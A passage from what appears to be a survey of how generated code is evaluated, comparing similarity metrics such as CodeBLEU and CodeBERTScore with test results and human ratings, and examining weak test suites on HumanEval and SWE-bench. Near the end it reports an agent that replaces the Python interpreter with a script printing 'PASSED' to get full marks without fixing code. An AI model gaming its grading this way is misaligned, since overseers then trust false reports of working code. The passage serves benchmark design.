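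A value above 1 means that equivalent pairs score higher on average, as they should. Dristi and Dwyer computed it twice, using the same 100 equivalent pairs each time but different non-equivalent pairs. First they followed Eghbali and Pradel and paired solutions to different problems. Then they paired programs with mutants whose output differed from the original's on every test input.

| Metric | Average score of mutants | Distinguishability with unrelated programs | Distinguishability with mutants |
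|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

With mutants, all four values fall below 1, so programs that never give the right output score higher than programs that always do.

CrystalBLEU goes from best to worst. It ignores common token sequences, and solutions to different problems share little else, so their average score is close to zero. Dividing by such a small number produces a large ratio. But a mutant shares nearly everything with the original, including the rare sequences that CrystalBLEU keeps, so filtering out common syntax doesn't help. CodeBERTScore drops little only because even its lowest scores are high, which keeps the ratio close to 1.

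The second calculation seems closer to what a metric for generated code has to do. Correct and incorrect candidates are usually attempts at the same task, so knowing that a metric can distinguish a palindrome checker from a sorting function is of little use.

Dristi and Dwyer also measured how far each score was from the true functional similarity. For comparison, they drew 854 ordinary pairs from CodeScore's test data and labeled them the same way. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the score and the label.

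| Metric | Ordinary pairs | All of LoCaL | Mutants only | Faster versions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| CodeScore | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The four metrics' average error rises from 0.30 to 0.77. A metric that always returned 0.5 could never be off by more than 0.5, so on LoCaL all four estimate functional similarity less accurately than a constant score would. The metrics did worse on whole programs than on single functions, which fits the earlier point that they miss bugs more easily in longer code.

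We should interpret these errors with caution. Only CodeScore's developers trained their metric to predict this number, so it is harsh to count a CodeBLEU of 0.5 for an equivalent pair as an error of 0.5. The averages also depend on the mix of pairs. Because 85% of LoCaL consists of mutants, a metric that always returned 0 would have an error of about 0.23, lower than those of all four metrics. Dristi and Dwyer also chose pairs they expected to mislead the metrics, so LoCaL doesn't show how often metrics are misled in an ordinary evaluation.

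About 60% of LoCaL's mutants have a surface similarity of at least 0.90 and a functional similarity of at most 0.10, but none of the 854 ordinary pairs in the sample do. However, 59 of the ordinary pairs (7%) are close to functionally equivalent even though they look quite different. This may mean that the problem in ordinary code is more often correct programs with a low surface similarity than near-copies that almost never work.

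### Do newer embeddings do better?

CodeBERTScore builds on CodeBERT, a 2020 network with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Newer embedding models might detect a reversed comparison.

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, used one of OpenAI's embedding models to score the similarity of pairs of programs. They made small edits to working programs and ran tests to see which edits changed the behavior. Pairs with a behavior-changing edit, such as `+` in place of `-`, had an average similarity of 0.87. Pairs with a harmless edit, such as new variable names or an extra line that does nothing, had 0.82. Two correct solutions to the same problem, one simple and one convoluted, had only 0.54. The scores partly reflect a program's purpose, since solutions to different problems had just 0.22.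 But on average, a broken copy still scored higher than a harmlessly edited one, and both scored higher than an independent solution that works.

Nikiema and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity is part of the problem, and report improvements of 24–66% for CodeBERT when they used Euclidean distance instead. This lowers the scores of non-equivalent pairs, but it also lowers those of equivalent pairs. Broken copies still score higher on average (0.76) than harmlessly edited ones (0.69).

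*EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) is a larger test, built from 939 Python tasks. It covers code search, where an embedding model has to find the right program for an English description. For each task, a language model wrote a correct function, up to ten tests, and four copies of the function (three for one task), each with a single small bug, such as a wrong comparison or a missing check for a special case. Kapoor and Khan kept a task only if the correct function passed all its tests and every buggy copy failed at least one. They put all 4,694 programs into one pool and had 23 embedding models rank the pool by similarity to each description.

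The best of these, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, ranked a working program first for 33.1% of the descriptions and always had one in its top ten. In 624 of the 628 cases where the top-ranked program was wrong, that program was a buggy copy of the right function.

Since a pool with four buggy copies per function is unusual, Kapoor and Khan also removed some of the buggy copies and computed how often working code would then rank first. The last column below, which is not from their paper, shows how often a random choice among the versions of the right function would pick working code.

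| Buggy copies left in the pool | Gemini Embedding 2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.976 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.613 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.507 | 0.409 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.331 | 0.214 | 0.20 |

A single buggy copy lowers Gemini's success rate from 99.3% to 67.8%. Gemini still beats a random choice, so its embeddings must carry some information about correctness.

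Most of the other models do worse than a random choice when all four copies are present. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, ranks working code first only 11.3% of the time. A plausible explanation is that each bug shifts the program's embedding slightly, which may move it closer to the description or further away. The correct version comes first only if all four bugs move their copies further away. If each were a coin toss, that would happen one time in sixteen, or 6%. Averaged over all 23 models, a buggy copy scores at least as high as the correct version 44% of the time. The correct version therefore beats a single copy 56% of the time, and it would beat all four about 10% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

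Bigger bugs are hardly easier to detect. Buggy copies that differ from the correct version by one character match or beat its score 43% of the time, and those that differ by more than 20 characters do so 40% of the time. Kapoor and Khan also combined up to four bugs in one function, tested this on four of the smaller models, and found no clear difference. A larger edit may change the score more, but it doesn't reliably lower it, so the averaging argument can't be the full explanation.

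This experiment compares a description with code, whereas a similarity metric compares code with code. Unlike most descriptions, a reference solution contains the correct operator. An exact copy of the reference always gets the top score, so the correct programs that can score below wrong ones are those written differently. Kapoor and Khan's result is therefore indirect evidence about metrics like CodeBERTScore. It shows that current embeddings represent a working function and its broken copy in almost the same way, and a metric that relies on such embeddings has little other information to distinguish them.

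### Can training on hard pairs fix this?

If metrics fail on deceptive pairs because their training data contained none, adding some might help. Dristi and Dwyer tried this with CodeScore. They trained it on 2,026 pairs and replaced a growing share with pairs from LoCaL. For testing, they held back the LoCaL pairs that came from PIE.

The error on the held-back pairs fell from 0.46 without any LoCaL data to 0.22 when a tenth of the training data came from LoCaL, and to 0.07 when all of it did. On ordinary pairs the error stayed between 0.40 and 0.48. Dristi and Dwyer describe this as retaining almost the same performance, which is true within the experiment, but there was little performance to lose. The versions of CodeScore in this experiment had far less training data than the published version and were already poor on ordinary pairs, where the published version has an error of 0.08.

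The gain on LoCaL may also come from a shortcut. The held-back pairs were produced the same way as the training pairs, and in both sets nearly all the programs that look almost identical to the original are broken, while nearly all the ones that look different work. A model could get a low error by treating close resemblance as a sign of broken code. Such a metric would reject a correct program that differs from the reference only in a variable name. LoCaL contains no set of correct near-copies that would reveal this.

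Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, ran a similar experiment that does include them. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write four variants of each program: a lightly edited copy, a new implementation of the same function, an unrelated program, and a look-alike that resembles the original but does something else. An embedding model called BGE-M3 classified almost every look-alike as equivalent to the original, with an F1 score of 0.003 (1 would be perfect). After training on all four kinds of variant, its F1 score on the look-alikes rose to 0.74, and it still recognized the lightly edited copies and the new implementations. A model that had only learned to reject similar-looking code would have rejected the lightly edited copies too, so this is better evidence that training can help. However, the look-alikes were probably easier to spot than one-token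 bugs. In the paper's printed example, the lightly edited copy has a CodeBLEU of 0.71 and the look-alike only 0.45.

A third experiment gives reason to doubt that findings about mutants apply to real candidates. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of correctness in the internal activity of four small language models. It compared their activity on correct programs and on mutants, then extracted the pattern that best separated the two. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use external libraries, this pattern separated mutants from correct programs with high accuracy, but it did not carry over to ranking programs that language models had written for the same tasks.

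### Do mutants resemble the mistakes that models make?

Mutants are convenient because each differs from a correct program in one known place, but language models often make other kinds of mistakes. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines 557 wrong solutions to HumanEval problems by six models from 2022 and 2023. Of these, 84% were more than 50 character edits away from a correct solution, and over half were more than 200 away. Most of these distances are to the benchmark's own solution, so they include harmless differences in naming and style and overstate how much was wrong. Still, many of the errors were ones MutPy would never produce, such as missing steps or a misunderstanding of the whole task.

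Some of the errors were as small as the changes that create mutants. One model wrote `n <= 8` where the task needed `n >= 8`. GPT-4 had to count sentences that begin with the word "I" but checked only for the letter, a mistake that adding one space would have fixed. But GPT-4 contributed just 18 of the 557 wrong solutions, so these figures mainly describe much weaker models and are a poor guide to what current models get wrong.

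More realistic bugs are hard to make on demand. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that even mutants written by language models have limited similarity to real bugs. In an early version of their benchmark, Kapoor and Khan gave a model more freedom in how it wrote wrong programs, but 127 of the 400 programs were correct.

An alternative is to collect bugs that people have made. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) did this for code search, using 467 bugs from open-source Java projects along with their fixes, and thousands of accepted and rejected submissions to programming contests. The best of 23 search models, Voyage-code-3, ranked the fixed version above the buggy one in 68.2% of the Java pairs. For contest submissions it ranked the correct program higher 59.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The first figure is close to Gemini's 67.8% with one planted bug,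 although the models, the languages and the bugs all differ. Models therefore have trouble telling working code from broken code even when the bugs are not artificial.

Some evidence does support similarity scores. *EmbeddedKittens* (2026) examined programs that students had written in Scratch, a visual language for beginners, and found that similarity between embeddings was a fair predictor of test results for most projects. For one project, it accounted for 44–49% of the variation. This makes sense if a half-finished program looks and behaves less like the solution than a nearly finished one. Fedrushkov, Kovalchuk and Aliev (2026) compared generated code with mutated versions of the original programs. They report that code-specific and neural metrics follow test pass rates more closely than text metrics do, although they too conclude that the field needs better metrics.

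The mutant results therefore matter most when a model has to repair a bug or speed up a program, because even a failed attempt then shares most of its text with the reference. When a model writes a function from scratch, right and wrong candidates both tend to differ from the reference in many places, and a wrong one may be less similar to the reference because it leaves something out.

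## How closely do similarity scores follow test results and human judgement?

Mutants and look-alikes show how badly a similarity metric can fail, but not how well it works on the programs that models ordinarily write. To measure that, researchers use the metric to score a model's answers to a benchmark, then correlate the scores with test results or programmers' ratings. The published correlations range from about 0.1 to nearly 1.

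Much of that range comes from differences in what counts as one data point. Each point is one program in a sample-level correlation and one model in a system-level correlation, which compares each model's average similarity score with its pass rate or average rating.

### Evidence in favor

Ren and colleagues introduced CodeBLEU and compared it with human ratings on three tasks: writing Java methods from descriptions, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. For each task, ten programmers rated the output of three or four systems on 50 inputs, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The table gives the system-level Pearson correlation with these ratings, which measures how close the points, one per system, lie to a straight line. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference.

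| Task | Systems compared | CodeBLEU | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 4 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.912 |
| Translating code | 4 | 0.970 | 0.940 | 0.968 |
| Fixing bugs | 3 | 0.979 | 0.923 | 0.999 |

These high correlations are each calculated from only three or four points. With three points, a metric unrelated to the ratings would still show a correlation as strong as 0.979, positive or negative, about 13% of the time. With four points, a correlation as strong as 0.977 would occur only about 2% of the time, so CodeBLEU probably does follow the ratings on the first two tasks.

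But so does every other measure in the table. The systems differed so much in quality (the translators ranged from a statistical phrase-matching system to human programmers) that even counting exact copies tracked the differences. With only four systems, the gap between 0.977 and 0.967 is no evidence that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU. Exact match did best for bug fixing, which Ren and colleagues attribute to small bugs usually having only one fix.

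Zhou and colleagues validated CodeBERTScore on individual samples, which is a harder test. To measure agreement with human preference, they used CoNaLa, a set of questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow that mostly take one line of Python to answer. Developers had already graded five models' answers for an earlier study. CodeBERTScore's Pearson correlation with the grades was 0.67, compared with 0.64 for chrF, 0.60 for BLEU and 0.54 for CodeBLEU, which was the lowest of the nine metrics they tried.

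For test results, they used Codex's solutions to HumanEval in four programming languages and computed Kendall's correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

C is the number of pairs of programs that the metric and the tests put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Zhou and colleagues compared only answers to the same question. A program either passes or fails, so every pair that counts contains one of each, and (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in which the working program has the higher score. Converted in this way, their results are:

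| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 78% | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| METEOR | 78% | 65% | 71% | 66% |
| chrF | 77% | 66% | 70% | 65% |
| CodeBLEU | 75% | 59% | 68% | 63% |
| BLEU | 74% | 56% | 70% | 62% |
| CrystalBLEU | 74% | 52% | 70% | 56% |

All the metrics beat the 50% expected from a coin toss, so they carry some information about correctness. But CodeBERTScore is practically tied with METEOR, a 2005 metric designed for translations. CodeBERTScore also had a small advantage, because Zhou and colleagues chose the network layer separately for each language, whereas a metric like BLEU has few settings to tune. Code with a higher CodeBERTScore is more likely to work, as they conclude, but in C++ and JavaScript the metric ranks a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

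### Three audits

In 2021, Chen and colleagues used BLEU to score all of Codex's HumanEval samples against the reference solutions, and plotted the scores of passing and failing programs separately for each problem. The distributions overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than passing ones. They concluded that a model with a better BLEU score may not write more working programs. They show plots for only four randomly chosen problems and give no correlation, but the plots are consistent with the 70% in the table, since the distributions must overlap if a metric puts three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

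In 2022, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues asked whether developers would also say that one model is better than another when its average similarity score is higher. They collected the CoNaLa grades that Zhou and colleagues later reused. Sixteen developers graded answers to 472 questions on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), with about 4.5 grades per answer.

Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and colleagues also built synthetic models. They took a real model's output and replaced between 1% and 30% of its worst answers with the best available ones, or did the reverse. This gave them 81 models. The next table covers pairs of models for which a metric showed a statistically significant difference, and gives the share in which the developers' grades did not confirm that difference. Scores are on a 0 to 100 scale.

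| Metric | 2–5 points apart | 5–10 points apart | More than 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ROUGE-L | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| RUBY | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| METEOR | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| BLEU | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% |

Evtikhiev and colleagues conclude that on this dataset, a model must score at least five points higher than another before one can be 95% certain that developers would also judge it better. By their figures, a five-point lead is enough on chrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY but falls just short on CodeBLEU, and BLEU requires a ten-point lead. Papers at the time often claimed progress based on a one-point lead.

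A tie is even less informative than a small lead. When a metric showed no significant difference between two models, the developers' grades did show one in 65–86% of cases, depending on the metric. In the clearest example, two real models had almost the same BLEU score, 33.0 for Codex and 33.1 for the older tranX, but the developers gave Codex 60 and tranX 40 on a 100-point scale. CodeBLEU and chrF both scored Codex well above tranX.

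The thresholds do not carry over to other data. Evtikhiev and colleagues repeated the study on classes that describe cards in the video game Hearthstone, which nearly all follow the same template. They recommend a threshold of two points for this dataset, but BLEU's results still failed to match the graders' judgement for more than a quarter of the pairs it scored over four points apart. They had only two real models for this dataset. They left out Codex because it had evidently seen the dataset in training and reproduced the reference solutions, and a similarity metric would have given those copies a perfect score.

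An average similarity score can be hard to interpret. One CoNaLa question asks how to join the strings in `['a', 'b', 'c']`. A weak model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which joins nothing and gets the list wrong, but its BLEU score is 48. A model that scored 48 on every question with answers this bad would have about the same average as one that solved half the questions perfectly and scored zero on the rest.

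Naik's 2024 audit is the least favorable to similarity scores. It covers 4,210 programs that ten models wrote for HumanEval and MBPP, and correlates each program's score with whether it passed its tests. The point-biserial correlation is 0.16 for CodeBERTScore, 0.10 for BERTScore, and slightly higher, at 0.19, for plain edit similarity. Given the spread of the scores and the share of programs that passed, a correlation of 0.16 means passing programs average only about 0.04 higher on CodeBERTScore than failing ones, a third of a standard deviation.

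Averages over whole models can mislead too. On MBPP, two of the ten models compare as follows:

| | WizardCoder-13B | CodeGemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 1.2% | 49.4% |
| CodeBERTScore (F1) | 0.752 | 0.749 |
| BERTScore | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Edit similarity | 0.237 | 0.229 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.043 | 0.241 |

WizardCoder solved 3 of the 257 tasks and CodeGemma solved 127, but the embedding metrics cannot tell them apart. CodeBLEU can.

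WizardCoder's pass rate is suspiciously low, and it is almost as low on HumanEval. The cause may be the format of its output, such as extra text around the code that kept it from running. If so, the code may have been better than the pass rate suggests, and CodeBERTScore may have been partly right. The example would still show that a model's average CodeBERTScore can fail to reveal that almost none of its output runs.

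### Single programs and whole models

CodeBERTScore's correlation of 0.16 is far below the values near 0.97 for CodeBLEU, but Naik's data contain both low and high correlations. CodeBERTScore's system-level correlation is 0.83 when calculated from the ten models' average scores and pass rates on MBPP in Naik's tables.

A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose passing programs score 0.04 higher on average and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, as in Naik's data. For a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing program, variation unrelated to correctness gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the passing program scores higher only about 59% of the time.

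Now compare two models that pass 70% and 20% of 257 tasks. Their expected averages differ by half of 0.04, or 0.02. Averaging over 257 tasks divides the random variation by √257, or about 16, which leaves 0.011. The better model therefore comes out ahead about 96% of the time. (Both percentages assume bell-shaped scores. Naik's are skewed, so the figures are only illustrative.)

This only works if the variation is random from task to task. A model that regularly uses different variable names from the reference, or adds comments, scores slightly lower on every task, and averaging cannot remove that. Naik found that replacing the variable names in the candidates with generic ones lowered the average CodeBERTScore from 0.879 to 0.847. This drop of 0.03 from a harmless renaming is almost as large as the 0.04 gap between failing and passing programs.

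A single unusual model can also greatly change a system-level correlation. On HumanEval, StarChat2 has by far the lowest CodeBERTScore of Naik's ten models (0.50) but passes a respectable 37% of the tasks. The correlation is 0.52 across all ten models and 0.97 without StarChat2.

The sample-level results of Naik and of Zhou and colleagues still differ, probably partly because they grouped programs differently for comparison. Zhou and colleagues used Kendall's correlation to compare only answers to the same question, while Naik pooled all tasks. Some tasks have a short, obvious solution that even a wrong attempt resembles, and others have a long reference that no correct answer closely resembles. Pooling adds these differences to the noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.42 for Python using Spearman's method, which ranks programs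 across questions. Their use of one model may also matter, since Naik's ten models wrote code in different ways. So may Naik's use of a point-biserial correlation, which is more sensitive than a rank correlation to extreme scores such as StarChat2's.

Human grades and test results also measure different things. A developer might give an answer with one small mistake a 3 out of 4, and its similarity score would also be high, but it would fail its tests. Similarity should therefore follow grades more closely than it follows test results, as it did for Zhou and colleagues. Their two results are not directly comparable, though, because they used one-line answers for the grades and whole functions for the tests.

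The grades are also noisy. Evtikhiev and colleagues decided against a sample-level analysis because earlier work on translation had found that a stable score takes about 15 grades per item, and they had 4.5. Zhou and colleagues used the same grades for a sample-level analysis. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, so CodeBERTScore's true correlation with developers' grades may be somewhat higher than 0.67.

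### Models from 2025

All the models in these studies are now old. *CONCUR* (2026) tests 23 newer ones on 115 tasks that ask for concurrent Java programs, in which several threads run at once. Ordinary tests are unreliable here because a bug may appear only when the threads run in a certain order. The benchmark therefore uses Java PathFinder, a tool that systematically explores possible orders, and counts a program as correct if it compiles and the tool finds no errors. Its version of CodeBLEU compares only syntax trees and data flow, without the two token-based parts.

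| Model | Correct programs | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 0.579 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 0.574 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 41.7% | 0.458 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 0.531 |

Across all 23 models, the published figures give a system-level correlation of about 0.72. The three strongest models have the three highest CodeBLEU scores, so the metric can roughly separate strong models from weak ones. But it does not help rank the top three, because their scores lie within 0.005 of each other, and GPT-5 comes second although it solved eleven more tasks than Claude Opus 4.1.

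The exceptions among the weaker models are large. Zephyr's CodeBLEU score is well above WizardCoder's, although nearly all of Zephyr's programs fail to compile. Running the compiler would show this without any tests, so it makes little sense to report CodeBLEU without at least checking whether the code compiles.

At the sample level, *CONCUR* confirms what Chen and colleagues saw in 2021. Correct programs have a somewhat higher median score, but the two groups' scores overlap substantially, and some incorrect programs outscore correct ones. Concurrency may be an unfavorable case for CodeBLEU, since a missing lock hardly changes a program's structure. The result is therefore a partial replication from one specialized area.

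Newer metrics have mostly been tested in the same way as older ones. *MATCH* (2025), for example, proposes an embedding metric trained to compare code with task descriptions, and evaluates it by its correlation with test results on HumanEval. Current models solve nearly all of HumanEval, so a good result there is weak evidence of how the metric would handle the mistakes these models still make.

### Code that fails but is still useful

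A weakness of tests is that they treat all failing programs alike. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of a request to remove the `None` values from a dictionary `d`, with the candidates `print(dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)))` and `list(d.values())`. Both fail, but the second doesn't attempt the task, whereas a programmer could fix the first in seconds by deleting the extra bracket and changing the condition so that it keeps zeros and empty strings.

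*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2023) studied how much this matters to programmers. The researchers recruited 49 professionals at a large technology company and showed them HumanEval tasks, each with the reference solution and a program by one of five models. Participants rated how useful the program would be as a starting point, whether it was equivalent to the reference, and how much effort it would take to correct. Excluding three careless participants left ratings for 290 programs.

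Participants rated all but two of the 77 programs that passed the tests as at least somewhat useful. They also rated 90 of the 213 failing programs (42%) as at least somewhat useful. One program that counted even and odd digits failed only on negative numbers, and a call to `abs` would have fixed it. Perceived usefulness correlated more closely with perceived effort (0.94) than with perceived accuracy (0.87).

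Dibia and colleagues then checked which automatic scores followed these ratings. Passing the tests had a correlation of about 0.61 with usefulness, edit similarity had 0.48 and BLEU had 0.36. They also tried a simple hybrid:

$$\text{hybrid} = \min(1,\ \text{pass} + \text{edit similarity})$$

Here, pass is 1 if the program passes all tests and 0 otherwise. A passing program gets 1 however it is written, and a failing program gets its edit similarity as partial credit. The hybrid's correlation with usefulness was 0.70, higher than that of either part alone. The improvement makes sense because failing programs that looked unlike the reference were mostly useless, though those that looked similar varied widely in usefulness.

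The study's design probably favors the hybrid. Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many tasks on which tests and similarity disagreed, which leaves more to gain from combining them. Participants could also see the reference solution, and they rated effort by how hard it would be to turn the program into something similar to it, whereas a programmer at work has no reference and has to find the bug first.

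In the palindrome example, candidate B works and gets a hybrid score of 1. Candidate A uses the wrong operator and fails, but its edit similarity of 0.99 gives it a hybrid score of 0.99. That would be absurd as a measure of correctness, because a model that made such a mistake in every program would score 99%.

Naik suggests using CodeBERTScore to measure editing effort, because its rank correlation with effort is 0.72 (Kendall) or 0.89 (Spearman). But Naik measures effort by edit similarity to the reference, not by observing people edit code, so the result shows only that two similarity metrics are correlated.

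Edit similarity is a mediocre guide to effort. Dibia and colleagues found that its correlation with the effort programmers expected was about 0.5, while the correlation for passing the tests was 0.62. This surprised them, because edit similarity directly counts the characters that have to change. A likely reason is that a working program, like Candidate B, needs no edits however much it differs from the reference.

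### When a similarity score is worth computing

Dibia and colleagues recommend tests wherever good ones exist, and consider edit similarity a reasonable substitute where running the code is too costly or risky. They argue that correct solutions rarely look very different from the reference, because programmers, and the models that learn from them, tend to write code in familiar ways. Naik's figures contradict this. GPT-4 passed 80% of the MBPP tasks, and its average edit similarity across all of them was 0.46. Even if all its failures had a similarity of zero, its working solutions would average only 0.57.

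A similarity score is easiest to justify for comparing systems on many tasks that have references but no usable tests. The systems should have similar coding styles, as two versions of the same model usually do, and the difference between their scores should be large. The five points that Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend are a minimum and apply only to the better metrics. On the available evidence, chrF is a better choice than BLEU. *David vs. Goliath*, the comparison of models that write driving scenarios, includes chrF and edit similarity, citing the studies of human judgment.

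Even when tests exist, similarity can add information about the programs that fail them. This is more useful for a coding assistant whose users will read and edit its suggestions than for an agent that runs its own code. The benefit shrinks as models improve, because the hybrid score differs from the pass rate only for failing programs. Dibia and colleagues advise keeping the pass rate and similarity separate when diagnosing a model's faults, since a failed test and a large edit distance need different fixes.

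Some recent benchmarks already report similarity scores and test results side by side. *DevBench* (2026) adds two similarity scores to pass@1 because they are fast and work across languages. One is the share of completions whose first line exactly matches the original, which is useful to know for a tool that completes code as the programmer types. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses pass@k as its main measure, and CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L only to describe how similar the output is to the reference. It includes a warning that similarity can vary even among correct solutions.

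Comparison with a reference may be the best automatic option for things that cannot run, such as the design of an unwritten program. Even then, a general-purpose metric is a poor choice. *OODEval* (2026) compared metrics with human ratings of object-oriented designs, which specify a program's classes and how they relate. A metric built for such designs, which compares class names, attributes, methods and relationships, had a correlation above 0.5 with the ratings. BLEU and CodeBERTScore followed the ratings much less closely.

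None of these uses involves choosing between two candidates for the same task. In Zhou and colleagues' data, someone choosing by the best metrics would pick the broken program over the working one a fifth to a third of the time.

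## How well do tests measure correctness?

A test runs the candidate on one input and checks the output, regardless of how the program produced it. A test suite therefore accepts Candidate B, the one-line palindrome checker, just as it accepts the reference solution. But tests can miss bugs because they cover only a few of the inputs a program could receive, and whoever decides what the right outputs are can make mistakes.

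### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a bug shows up on a share p of all possible inputs. A test with a randomly chosen input misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Number of tests | Bug on 10% of inputs | Bug on 1% of inputs | Bug on 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 43% | 92% | 99% |
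| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

MBPP has three tests per problem and HumanEval averages 7.7, so on either benchmark a bug that affects one input in a hundred would usually go undetected. Detecting it with 95% probability takes 299 random tests.

Test writers rarely choose inputs at random, though, and which inputs they choose can matter more than how many. On random five-letter strings, Candidate A, the palindrome checker with the reversed comparison, gives the wrong answer for only one string in 676. Even 1,000 random tests would miss its bug 23% of the time, but a single test with a palindrome would expose it. Ten tests that all take the same path through a program may be worth little more than one.

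### Wrong programs that pass

A test suite can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a wrong program that passes every test, and a false failure is a correct program that fails one.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, looked for incorrect code that passes HumanEval's tests. In one task, a function must return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. It passed because the numbers in HumanEval's tests happened to come out of the set in ascending order. It fails when both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`.

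Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to expose such errors. It gives ChatGPT the reference solution and prompts it for about 30 difficult inputs per task. It then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. It runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers also wrote conditions that discard invalid inputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task.

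GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the new ones, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Some rankings also changed. Phind-CodeLlama went from about two points behind ChatGPT to nearly four points ahead.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues selected a subset that reached the same branches of the code, caught the same mutants and rejected the same wrong programs written by other models. The subset averaged 16 tests per task, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, almost as low as on the full set. A small set of tests can therefore be nearly as strict as one with hundreds, but the researchers needed the full set to select it.

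The same study found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected December 31, 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the benchmark's own tests revealed this. A similarity metric that used this reference would have given candidates higher scores for having the same bug.

Current benchmarks mostly give a model a whole project instead of one function. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe how it works. The model receives the code as it was before a bug was fixed, along with the issue, the users' description of the problem. It has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the original developers' fix and should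 now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The second group checks whether the patch has broken anything else.

The developers wrote the first group of tests to confirm their own fix, not to separate all correct patches from incorrect ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests that reach code the original tests never ran. They also had a language model write incorrect patches that passed, then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

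Some of those rejections are debatable. In one task, the web framework Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The reference patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 of the models' patches don't. They passed the original test because its only password was already a string. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong because they fail if the password is a number. But the issue, as they summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords, so the new test arguably adds a requirement.

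A second audit, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), applied a stricter standard to SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks used to train coding agents. It counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script then exposed a regression, meaning that the original code and the reference patch gave the same output and the candidate gave a different one. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches by a small model, 26.1% were wrong by this standard. The standard misses patches that merely leave the job half done, but it may also count some correct patches as wrong. When two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the patches counted as wrong by hand, one judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12. A false-pass rate of around a fifth seems plausible for both collections.

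Patches can also pass without the tests running. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, wrote an agent that edits no source code and instead replaces the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". The agent earned full marks under the grading setup of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, because the tests ran in the same container the agent had just used. More tests would not have prevented this. Dan and colleagues now copy each patch into a fresh container before testing it.

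### Correct programs that fail

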